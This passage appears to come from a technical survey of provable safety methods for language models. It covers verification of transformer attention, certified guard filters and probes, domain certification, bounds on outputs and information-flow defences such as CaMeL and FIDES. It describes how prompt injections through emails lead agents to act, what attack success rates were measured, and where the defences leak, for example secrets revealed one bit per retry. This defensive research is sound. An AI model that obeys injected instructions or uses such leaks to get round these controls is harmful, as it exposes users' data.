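Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a neat way to choose between the planes. If $A$ and $B$ are their heights, the lower of the two is $A-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$. The verifier can then replace the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$, as in the small example, which gives the bound

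$$qk \le (1-\alpha)A + \alpha B.$$

An optimiser can adjust $\alpha$ separately for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice wastes time but cannot make the proof invalid.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the query-key product is a deeper obstacle to verifying attention than softmax, which people often blame. If the query can vary, finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm exists even with softmax.

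Softmax can still make the bounds loose. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 5, and the exponential of each token's score lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. To find a lower bound on the weighted average, a crude verifier gives the last two tokens their lowest weights, which yields $0.2\times1+0.2\times5=1.2$. But the first token would then need a weight of 0.6, which is above its maximum of 0.5. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 within their ranges raises the bound to 1.3. The true minimum is 1.4, which occurs when the exponentials are 2, 2 and 1.

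Vertex-Softmax finds this minimum exactly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that the worst case always gives the tokens with the smallest values their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. Once the verifier has sorted the tokens by value, it only has to find the cut-off, so 16 tokens need 17 checks instead of 65,536. They also prove that this is the best bound obtainable from the score intervals alone. A tighter bound needs information that the intervals don't contain, such as whether two scores rise together.

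Layer normalisation divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation, so verifying it means bounding a quotient whose numerator and denominator depend on the same uncertain numbers. Liu and colleagues leave the variance calculation out of their standard test models, which makes those models easier to verify than most networks in use.

Bounds get looser with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a small two-layer network. The output bounds were 0.88 wide on average for a small input region and 2,767 wide for a region ten times as large. The widths fell to 0.49 and 8.9 when the method also enforced that attention weights sum to 1 and that layer normalisation limits the size of its outputs.

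### How far the 2026 methods reach

These are the main results for methods with a reported running time:

| Method | Network | Input region | Result | Time | Strict proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex-Softmax with CROWN | One transformer block that reads handwritten digits | Every pixel changes by up to 2% of its range | 14.3% of correctly classified images certified, against 10.2% with CROWN alone | 1.1 seconds per image | Yes, apart from rounding |
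| ReLU-based refinement | Six-layer text encoder for sentiment | The embedding of one word | A certified radius up to 3.6 times the baseline's | 11 to 16 minutes per problem | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Certified interpretability | BERT-tiny, a very small text classifier | Every embedding entry changes by up to 0.002 | 95% of predictions certified | 0.7 seconds per input | No |
| Certified interpretability | GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters | Every embedding entry changes by up to 0.002 | 90% of next-token choices certified among 20 candidates, 40% among all tokens | 18 seconds per input | No |

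Vertex-Softmax makes a much bigger difference in simpler networks. For a classifier with one attention layer that only had to tell 0s from 1s, it raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% when pixels could change by 3%. In the full block, the exact softmax calculation took about 0.02% of the running time and bounding the scores, values and later layers took nearly all the rest, so softmax is evidently no longer the main bottleneck there.

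The refinement by Liu and colleagues comes in two versions. One chooses between the two planes by a simple rule. On six layers, it certified a radius up to 1.8 times the baseline's and took about 10% to 20% longer. The other optimises the slopes and certified a radius up to 3.6 times the baseline's, but took more than 80 times as long. Both radius gains are the best cases among the 140 problems for each model. A developer also can't tell from these relative gains whether the larger radius reaches any other word.

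Ataei tested a different approach on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. His method relaxes the problem into a convex program that tracks where a head attends together with what it reads. Its overestimate shrinks with the square of the radius of the input region, which consists of the normalised tokens that the head receives. The bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But they cover only one head at a time, and finding which prompts produce tokens in the region would still require bounding all the layers below.

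Of the work covered here, only Zhang and colleagues report end-to-end results for a language model of GPT-2's size, and those results are not strict proofs. They approximate the layers by a linear function around the original prompt and add a margin for the approximation error. To set the margin, they measure how much the network's slopes change at 30 points in the region, take the largest change, and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The largest of 30 samples may be well below the true maximum.

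The team has a proved limit on the approximation error, and argues that soundness is safe because this limit is always larger than the estimate. That doesn't follow, since the true error could lie between the two. In their check on a small network, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the proved limit, so the true error could be 75 times the estimate and still be within the limit. They tested 450 cases and found no counterexamples, which is encouraging but doesn't prove soundness.

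Their results for the first layer of attention do not depend on sampling. For changes of up to 0.001 to each embedding entry, they prove that the most-attended token in GPT-2's first layer stays the same in 70.2% of cases, taking about five seconds per input. Attacks changed the most-attended token in 27.3% of cases, so no method could have certified more than 72.7%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, much further below the 90.9% upper limit set by attacks, and took about 45 minutes per input.

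### How errors grow from layer to layer

A Lipschitz constant gives a quicker and cruder bound. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Suppose a guard model's score is 2 above the blocking threshold and its Lipschitz constant is 100. Any change that gets past the guard must then move the input by at least 0.02. A deep network's constant is usually calculated by multiplying the constants of its layers, so it can become very large.

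Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, uses the same idea to compare two versions of a model. He copies each layer of a language model into a simpler format that others can inspect, and asks how far the rebuilt model can drift from the original. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest error that the copy of layer $i$ makes on any input, and let $L_i$ be that layer's Lipschitz constant. If the two models already differ by $e_i$ before layer $i$, then after it they differ by at most

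$$e_{i+1} \le L_i\,e_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Applying this to all $n$ layers, numbered from 0, gives

$$\text{total error} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1} L_j\right).$$

If a network has 22 layers, each with a constant of 1.5, an error in the first layer passes through 21 more layers and can grow by a factor of $1.5^{21}$, or about 5,000. An error of 0.001 could become 5. If every constant were 1, the error could not grow.

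A constant of 1.5 is plausible. TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model in Andric's main experiment, has 22 layers. When he weakened part of one layer, he measured a change of 4.26 at that layer and 42.23 at the end, six layers later, an average growth of about 1.47 per layer. But he measured this only on particular prompts, and the upper bounds he calculated for five of the layers range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 21 later layers had a constant of 160,000, the first layer's error could grow by a factor of about $10^{109}$. The theorem would still be correct, but its bound would be too large to be useful.

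Andric proved only the rule for adding up the errors, using the proof checker Lean 4. The theorem needs an $\varepsilon_i$ that holds for every input, but his values are the largest errors on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. He assumes the Lipschitz condition. The constants he certified with a verifier cover only the feed-forward parts of five layers, and only within a limited region.

The rebuilt TinyLlama predicted the test text almost exactly as well as the original, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) that differed by about 0.00006. Andric had copied the original weights into the new format without simplifying them, so the match shows only that the copy runs properly. Getting a similar match from a simplified model that people could understand would be much harder.

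### Small balls and real attacks

An attacker can change the pixels of an image slightly, so a small ball around the image contains real attacks. With text, the attacker chooses tokens, each with one fixed embedding. The points between these embeddings do not correspond to anything the attacker can type.

Zhang and colleagues use radii for BERT-tiny and GPT-2 that are between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other prompt. Against an attacker who can only type, a certificate for this region covers just the original prompt, and running the model once would establish the same thing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. These certificates make more sense when the attacker can change the input numbers directly, as with images or sound.

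A paraphrase usually changes many tokens at once. Adding a long passage also changes the number of tokens, which these regions hold fixed. Zhang and colleagues did build one region around five paraphrases of equal length, and it was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. But they used it only to bound attention in BERT-tiny's first layer, and a sixth paraphrase could lie outside it.

A more practical region starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. The verifier draws the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, and treats every point in it as a possible input. With five substitutes for each of ten words, a single calculation covers $6^{10}$ prompts, or about 60 million. The box also contains points that match no word, so the proof is harder to find but still valid. Liu and colleagues suggest using their verifier with such boxes. For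 a single attention head, Ataei can find the exact worst case over the listed substitutes without including the extra points.

The end-to-end GPT-2 result also covers only the next token, while a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds. If each step had an independent 90% chance of receiving a certificate, only about 12% of 20-token answers would have one for every step. Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the answer can change even if the most likely token stays the same. A proof would therefore have to bound the probabilities of the possible outputs. In a conversation, the attacker can read the answer and send a new message, which lies outside the region the proof covers. As with smoothing, a proof that the answer stays the same does not show that the original answer was safe.

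### Guard models and probes

A guard model avoids the problem of long answers because it produces only one verdict per text. Guard models with billions of parameters are still far too large for these methods. But DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter for erase-and-check, has six layers, as many as the deepest encoder that Liu and colleagues verified.

Verifying such a filter could also close a gap in erase-and-check, which covers added tokens but not replaced ones. Suppose the verifier proves that the filter flags a harmful request under every permitted substitution. If an attacker substitutes some words and also adds a few tokens, one of the deletions in erase-and-check removes the additions. This leaves a version of the request that the filter provably flags. Before relying on such a guarantee, a developer would have to show that:

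1. The region contains every permitted substitution. This is harder than it sounds, because a substitute may split into a different number of tokens from the original word.
2. The verifier handles the filter exactly as deployed, with full layer normalisation, and no step depends on a sampled estimate.
3. Rounding cannot reverse a verdict. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that their theorems assume exact arithmetic, while their main experiments use ordinary floating-point numbers. In the results they checked, no certified margin was close enough to zero for rounding to matter.
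4. A useful share of realistic harmful requests receive certificates, with substitution lists long enough to trouble an attacker.

Speed is less of an obstacle, since the developer can run the verifier before deployment. Verifying 500 requests at 16 minutes each would take just under six days, though wider regions may take longer. The certificates would cover only those 500 requests and their variations. For other harmful requests, the developer would have to run the verifier again or estimate the certified share from a random sample.

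Activation probes are much easier to bound. The basic probe from the first section computes a score, then converts it into a probability. If the activations move by a distance $r$, the score changes by at most $\lVert W\rVert r$, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector $W$. For example, if a harmful exchange scores 3 above the threshold and $\lVert W\rVert$ is 0.5, the activations must move by at least 6 before the probe can miss the exchange.

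However, the attacker controls the prompt, not the activations. Turning the probe's bound into a guarantee about prompts would require proving how far a change of wording can move the protected model's activations. None of the methods above can prove this for a model the size of a modern chatbot. For now, the probe's certificate is useful against small numerical disturbances, such as those from running the model at lower precision, if the developer can bound them.

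An internal signal that looks right on examples may still be unstable. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues certified that, under changes of up to 0.0005 per embedding entry, one head's most-attended token stayed the same on all 60 test prompts. They could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. The missing certificates do not prove that the second head is unstable, but a developer would have less reason to build a defence on it.

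| Part | Small guard model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The guard flags the prompt | The probe's score stays above the threshold |
| Threat set | A given harmful request with listed substitutes for chosen words | All activations within a distance $r$ of those for a given harmful exchange |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the weights | Everything, including the weights |
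| Strength | Certain, for each request that receives a certificate | Certain, if $\lVert W\rVert r$ is smaller than the margin above the threshold |
| Trusted parts | The verifier, its treatment of rounding, the division into tokens, and unchanged weights | The arithmetic, unchanged weights, and a separate proof that the attacker cannot move the activations further than $r$ |

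## Bounding what the model can output under any prompt

The certificates in the last two sections cover inputs near a known prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead start from an unwanted answer and limit the probability that the system gives it in response to any prompt. The threat set is every string an attacker could type, regardless of its distance from a known prompt.

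The method is meant for services with a narrow subject, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. It uses two language models. The main model, $L$, is a capable general model that takes the prompt and generates candidate answers. The guide model, $G$, is much smaller and trained only on text about the permitted subject. It never receives the prompt, and only computes how probable the candidate answer would be as, for example, medical text. An attacker can therefore influence $G$ only through the answer.

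### The algorithm and its proof

The algorithm, called VALID, handles a prompt $x$ as follows:

1. $L$ writes a candidate answer $y$, which is $N$ tokens long.
2. The system computes $L(y\mid x)$, the probability that $L$ writes exactly $y$ in reply to $x$, and $G(y)$, the probability that $G$ assigns to the same text.
3. The system returns $y$ if
$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$
where the developer chooses $k$.
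4. Otherwise it discards $y$ and $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

With $k=5$, for example, $L$'s probability may exceed $G$'s by an average factor of $2^5 = 32$ per token.

To derive the bound, take one unwanted answer $y$ and any prompt $x$. If $L(y\mid x)$ is greater than $2^{kN}G(y)$, the test rejects $y$ every time, so the system never returns it. If $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, that is also the most by which any single attempt can add to the probability of returning $y$. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the probability $M(y\mid x)$ that the whole system returns $y$ satisfies

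$$M(y\mid x) \le T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. The bound therefore holds for every prompt.

If an attacker makes $L$ too likely to write an unwanted answer, the test in step 3 rejects that answer. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If the prompt tells $L$ to repeat the sentence, $L$ will almost certainly write it, and the ratio becomes too large. If the prompt asks which animal drinks milk, the sentence may pass the test, but $L$ will seldom write it.

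Suppose the unwanted answer is ten tokens of advice on tax fraud, and $G$ gives each token an average probability of 1/1,024, or $2^{-10}$. Then $G(y)$ is $2^{-100}$. With $k=5$ and one attempt, the bound is

$$2^{50}\times 2^{-100} = 2^{-50} \approx 9\times 10^{-16}.$$

Five attempts raise it to about $4\times10^{-15}$. If an attacker finds a prompt to which $L$ gives this answer 90% of the time, the logarithm in step 3 is about 99.8. This exceeds the limit of 50, so the system never returns this answer in response to that prompt.

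### Tight bounds and lost answers

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main model was Gemma-2-2B for the first two subjects and Llama-3-8B for medicine. The guides had 34 million to 184 million parameters. They used existing text on other subjects, such as film reviews and general-knowledge answers, as the unwanted answers.

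They first set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers. At that setting, in each of the three subjects, 95% of the unwanted answers had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For medicine, the median bound was about $10^{24}$ times smaller than the probability that $L$ alone gives the same answer to an ordinary question.

The worst answer on the list matters more to a developer than the median one. Emde and colleagues call a system $\varepsilon$-domain-certified if no unwanted answer has a probability above $\varepsilon$ under any prompt. For the medical list, they reached $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ while rejecting 15% of permitted answers.

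They also measured how certification affects accuracy on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the test accepted the benchmark's own written answer, so these scores do not measure the answers the system itself would write.

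The results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The score was 37.1% at $\varepsilon=1$, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1, and 14.1% at $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. A more lenient threshold raised the score to 65%, so the test was evidently rejecting many correct medical answers. One likely reason is that the guide was trained on research questions, and exam answers are written differently. Allowing more attempts generally reduces false refusals. In the medical experiments, five attempts roughly halved them at most thresholds and made the bound only five times larger.

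### From one answer to all unwanted answers

The theorem limits the probability of one exact answer, but a developer usually wants to limit the probability of any unwanted answer. Let $F_N$ be the set of all unwanted answers with $N$ tokens, and let $G(F_N)$ be their total probability under the guide. Adding up the individual bounds gives

$$\Pr[\text{the system returns a member of } F_N] \le T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(F_N).$$

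With $k=5$ and ten tokens, the bound is useful only if $G(F_N)$ is well below $2^{-50}$. Sampling from $G$ cannot realistically establish that, because by the $3/n$ rule from the third section, even bringing the bound down to 1 would take more than $3\times10^{15}$ samples with no unwanted outputs among them.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and certify a finite list of answers instead. This weakens one of their examples, in which a service handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one unwanted answer a year. They recommend an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$, which is right for one particular answer. But if the list has 10,000 answers, the bounds together allow about 3,000 unwanted ones a year.

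The developer can calculate the bound for a new unwanted answer by running $G$ once, without searching for attacks. However, each paraphrase of that answer has its own bound, which may be far higher if the wording resembles text from the permitted subject.

How well this method works therefore depends on the guide. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* that a guide trained from scratch on limited data may fail to separate texts that share a style and vocabulary. They instead fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, which already has broad language skills, on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 others. They report better rejection of unwanted answers and tighter bounds for two of their four versions.

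One of those two replaces the guide's probability with a score from a classifier. The bound on each answer still holds, because the proof requires only a positive number that doesn't depend on the prompt. But a classifier's scores for all possible answers can have any total, unlike a language model's probabilities, which add up to 1. This makes adding up the bounds over a large set of answers even less informative.

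Even a good guide checks whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is correct. Emde and colleagues concede that theirs probably cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice. The guide also doesn't take the question into account. A guide trained on tax advice would accept "Once a year" as an answer about how often to file a tax return, but it would also accept it as an answer about how often to shower.

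For these reasons the method suits narrow services better than general assistants. A general assistant's guide would have to give reasonable probabilities to text about chemistry, computer security and almost everything else people ask about. Many harmful answers would then also receive fairly high probabilities, so their bounds would be useless.

### Long answers and repeated queries

If $g$ is the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean), the bound becomes

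$$T\,(2^k g)^N.$$

With $k=5$, each extra token makes the bound 32 times smaller if $g=1/1{,}024$, but doubles it if $g=1/16$. Short answers are hard to certify even when $g$ is small, because there are few factors to multiply. For the medical tests, Emde and colleagues focused on answers of at least ten tokens and removed ambiguous ones such as "10 million people every year", which could describe a disease.

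The test has a less obvious weakness on long answers because it averages over all tokens. For example, a 200-token answer might contain 180 tokens of ordinary medical text, where the logarithm of the ratio averages 3 per token, and a 20-token unwanted passage, where it averages 10. The overall average is 3.7, so the answer passes at $k=5$.

The theorem may still give this exact answer a tiny bound. But an attacker who wants the passage will accept any medical text around it, so the bounds for all the possible surrounding texts must be added together. The sum is a useful limit only if the guide's probability for the passage is below $2^{-1000}$, or $2^{-50}$ per token. A developer could apply the test separately to every 20-token stretch, given the text before it. This would limit the passage's probability much more tightly, but each extra test adds a chance of a false refusal.

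The bound covers every prompt, including one that an attacker wrote after studying earlier replies, so the probability that a listed answer appears at least once in $n$ requests is at most $n\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and ten requests per second, this limit reaches 1 after less than three hours. At $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$ it would take years, but that value is close to the setting that cut the PubMedQA score to 47.7%. The theorem does not cover a text that an attacker requests in several pieces and then puts together, because each piece is a separate, shorter answer.

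### Exploring the answers to one prompt

Another group of methods fixes the prompt and calculates how likely the model's answer is to have a given property. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token and multiplies the probability so far by that token's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{150}$ answers of 32 tokens, so these methods can explore only part of the tree.

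*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit. All other tokens lead to a single dead end. A standard program for checking probabilistic systems then computes, for example, the probability that the text ever becomes biased.

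For the prompt "The player won because", the calculated probability that Mistral-7B produces male-leaning text within five tokens was 3.65%. The calculation took about 13 hours. At each step, it kept adding tokens until they covered 80% of the probability or it had 15 of them. Over five steps, this can leave out as much as 67% of the total probability, and more wherever 15 tokens cover less than 80%. The 3.65% is therefore exact for the tree of kept tokens but only a lower bound for the real model.

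*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) keeps track of this unexplored probability. Its program always expands the most likely unfinished answer, and an automatic checker labels each finished one as acceptable or not. If finished acceptable answers account for 70% of the probability, unacceptable ones for 20% and unfinished ones for 10%, the model's probability of giving an acceptable answer lies between 70% and 80%. The bounds hold whenever the program stops. The paper also proves that no other search order can resolve every answer above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

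*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches only for harmful answers, to compute a lower bound on the probability that the model gives one. If harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling may find none, which leaves a bound of zero. The method therefore uses the model's activations to steer the search towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to those it finds. Poor steering weakens the bound but never makes it false. Because it is only a lower bound, the method can prove that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

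BEAVER can prove that a model is at least 90% likely to give an acceptable answer to a prompt, or that it is less likely than that. Wadhwa and colleagues call the first kind of prompt safe, the second risky, and the rest open. They tested five open-weight models with 300 prompts per task. When Llama-3.3-70B had to continue provocative text without becoming toxic, BEAVER found 279 prompts risky, 1 safe and 20 open. A sampling method with the same computing budget could prove only 34 risky. On a task about insecure code, BEAVER left 46% of the cases open across the five models.

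Each prompt took about two minutes, but the answers had at most 32 tokens, and anything harmful after that point would not count. The results also depend on the checker, which was a toxicity classifier in one task, so the problem of defining harm from the second section applies here too. A prompt can count as "safe" even if it fails 10% of the time, and someone who submits such a prompt 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer.

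### When the attacker chooses the prompt

A bound from BEAVER holds for only one prompt, so it does not cover the others an attacker could send. A prompt that tells the model to repeat an answer can raise that answer's probability from almost zero to almost one. Even when Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with near-synonyms such as "athlete" and "contestant", the probability of male-leaning text varied considerably.

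Checking many prompts helps only partly. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from combinations of ordinary requests and adversarial instructions. For a task about leaking email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations are risky for every model. *Lumos* (2025) samples 50 jailbreaks at random for each request. On Qwen3-4B, the certified probability of a safe answer was between 79% and 100% for some requests and between 0% and 21% for others.

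Bad results on such samples carry over to real attackers, because anyone with access to the collection can pick its most successful prompts and do at least as well as a random draw. The third section explains why good results do not carry over.

A bound for one prompt is enough when no attacker can change the prompt, as when a company runs the same instructions on trusted data every night. The guide model in domain certification has no prompt, so a search like BEAVER's could in principle bound $G(F_N)$ once and complete the guarantee for all unwanted answers of a given length. In the ten-token example, however, the search would have to leave less than $2^{-50}$ of the probability unexplored, and on the toxicity task BEAVER left an average of about 22% unexplored for Llama-3.3-70B.

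| Part | Domain certification | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The system does not return a particular unwanted answer | The answer passes an automatic checker |
| Threat set | Every prompt | One fixed prompt |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything except the random draws, including both models' weights | Everything, but the attacker cannot change the prompt |
| Strength | A failure probability of at most $T\cdot2^{kN}\cdot G(y)$ per request | A pass probability that certainly lies between the two computed bounds |
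| Trusted parts | The code, the random numbers, and probabilities that match how $L$ really chooses its tokens | The code, the checker, unchanged weights, the same way of choosing tokens, and the length limit |

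## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads hostile text

No method in the last three sections can prove that a large model will ignore an instruction hidden in a web page. The attacker can write anything on the page, at any length, so most attacks fall far outside a certified radius. Domain certification covers every prompt, but it limits the probability that the model produces particular texts, not what an agent does with its tools.

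Test results offer little reassurance either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model read while working as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred.

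Many researchers therefore now assume that the model may obey any instruction it reads, and prove limits on the actions that the trusted code around it will allow. The monitor in the first section, which allows email only to colleagues, is a small example.

This assumption rules out any defence that depends on the model following the defender's instructions. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that no reversible marking helps in the worst case, because for every model that obeys a plain instruction there could be another that obeys the marked version. A real model may ignore marked instructions some of the time, but a security proof cannot rely on that.

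### Labels for trust and secrecy

An agent that can send messages only to a list of permitted recipients can still send a colleague on that list something they should not see. To prevent this, the trusted code needs a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Information-flow control keeps this record by attaching labels to data. An integrity label lists who could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it also combines their labels:

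$$\text{writers}(z) = \text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y), \qquad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y).$$

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both. Many systems simplify the integrity label to "trusted" or "untrusted", and label anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted.

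Language models make these labels spread quickly. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the combined label of the whole prompt. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, every later tool call it proposes counts as untrusted. A rule against untrusted calls that have consequences then blocks nearly everything useful the agent could do.

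The usual remedy, which Willison proposed in 2023, is to use two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns an answer, but has no tools. An instruction hidden in that text can make the answer wrong, but it cannot add a tool call.

### One email summary in CaMeL and FIDES

Suppose the office worker asks the agent to summarise the last three emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), would handle the request roughly like this:

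1. The planning model sees only the office worker's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the manager.
2. A trusted interpreter runs the program and records the source and permitted readers of every value.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, which takes on the combined labels of all three.
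4. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks its labels against a policy, for example that the manager may read everything that went into it.

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, has no program to follow. Its planning model chooses one step at a time:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
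2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents of that variable. FIDES puts the summary in a new variable.
3. The planning model requests a message to the manager, with the summary variable as its text. FIDES inserts the text, checks the labels and sends the message.

In both systems, the attacker's instruction reaches only a model without tools. Trusted text determines whether a message is sent and to whom, so the policy can allow the message even though its content is untrusted. The attacker can still make the summary false or empty. If the manager isn't permitted to read one of the emails, the confidentiality check blocks the summary even when there is no attack.

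Some tasks are harder to do safely because the next step depends on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar only if one of the emails asks for one. For these, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and let the planning model see the answer. Costa and colleagues justify this exception by arguing that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. But the attacker may still control that bit, and ten such answers can select among 1,024 courses of action.

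### What the two systems guarantee and what they cost

The classic guarantee for secrets is noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs. Let $O(a,s)$ be everything the attacker sees when the untrusted text is $a$ and the secrets are $s$. Noninterference requires, for every $a$ and every pair of secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$O(a,s_1) = O(a,s_2).$$

Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It forbids secret data from flowing directly into anything the attacker can see, but does not limit what the attacker can infer from the agent's choice of actions. An agent that sends "yes" if a private file mentions a merger and "no" otherwise would satisfy explicit secrecy, since both words are public. Noninterference would rule out this agent, but it would also rule out nearly every publicly visible action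 after the agent has read anything secret.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Dongol notes that in its strict mode, its labels are meant to follow decisions as well as data, which would catch the merger example. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two gaps in its tracking. First, CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. If a variable keeps its old value because an account balance is high, it also keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. Second, ordinary Python code outside the tracked program tries again after a policy check stops a run. Whether the check stops a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret.

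Costa and colleagues measured what their guarantee costs by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with one:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
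| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

On average across the four environments, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50% under the same checks. The gain came from hiding untrusted text in variables, which GPT-4o often used wrongly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under these checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, so the checks may well reduce a current model's completion rate less.

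Costa and colleagues got the zeros for injections by counting successes by hand, after finding that AgentDojo's automatic scorer had misjudged some cases. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers have no such list of future attacks and may mislabel fields, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and uses about 2.8 times the normal number of tokens. These figures come from a different model, so they don't show that CaMeL is more useful than FIDES. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. FIDES also needs extra model calls, but its developers describe this overhead without giving figures.

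### A programming language with the guarantee built in

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for agents in general, not just one design, so they created the LLMbda calculus, a very small programming language for agents. Every value in the language carries a label, and every step of computation passes the labels on. The conversation with the model also has a label, so after an untrusted email enters the conversation, the model's replies count as untrusted.

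A program can avoid this by forking the conversation, which means making a temporary copy of it. The model would summarise the emails in the copy, and the program would then discard the copy and keep only the summary, which is still labelled untrusted. The main conversation never contains the emails, so it remains trusted. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas here the programmer decides where to put it.

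The central theorem is that every program in the calculus satisfies a form of noninterference, including agents that generate code with a model and then run it. This makes the result much broader than a proof about one planning loop. Because a model's output is partly random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer sees rather than single outcomes. It also allows a run to reveal a little information by failing to finish, so a developer who restarts failed runs from outside the interpreter could recreate CaMeL's retry problem.

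Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the calculus includes an explicit instruction for marking data as trusted. A second theorem shows that using this instruction preserves the confidentiality guarantee. Every exception appears in the program's text, where an auditor can find it. Garby and colleagues object that with FIDES's yes-or-no exception, nobody looking at a particular run can tell an intended exception from a leak.

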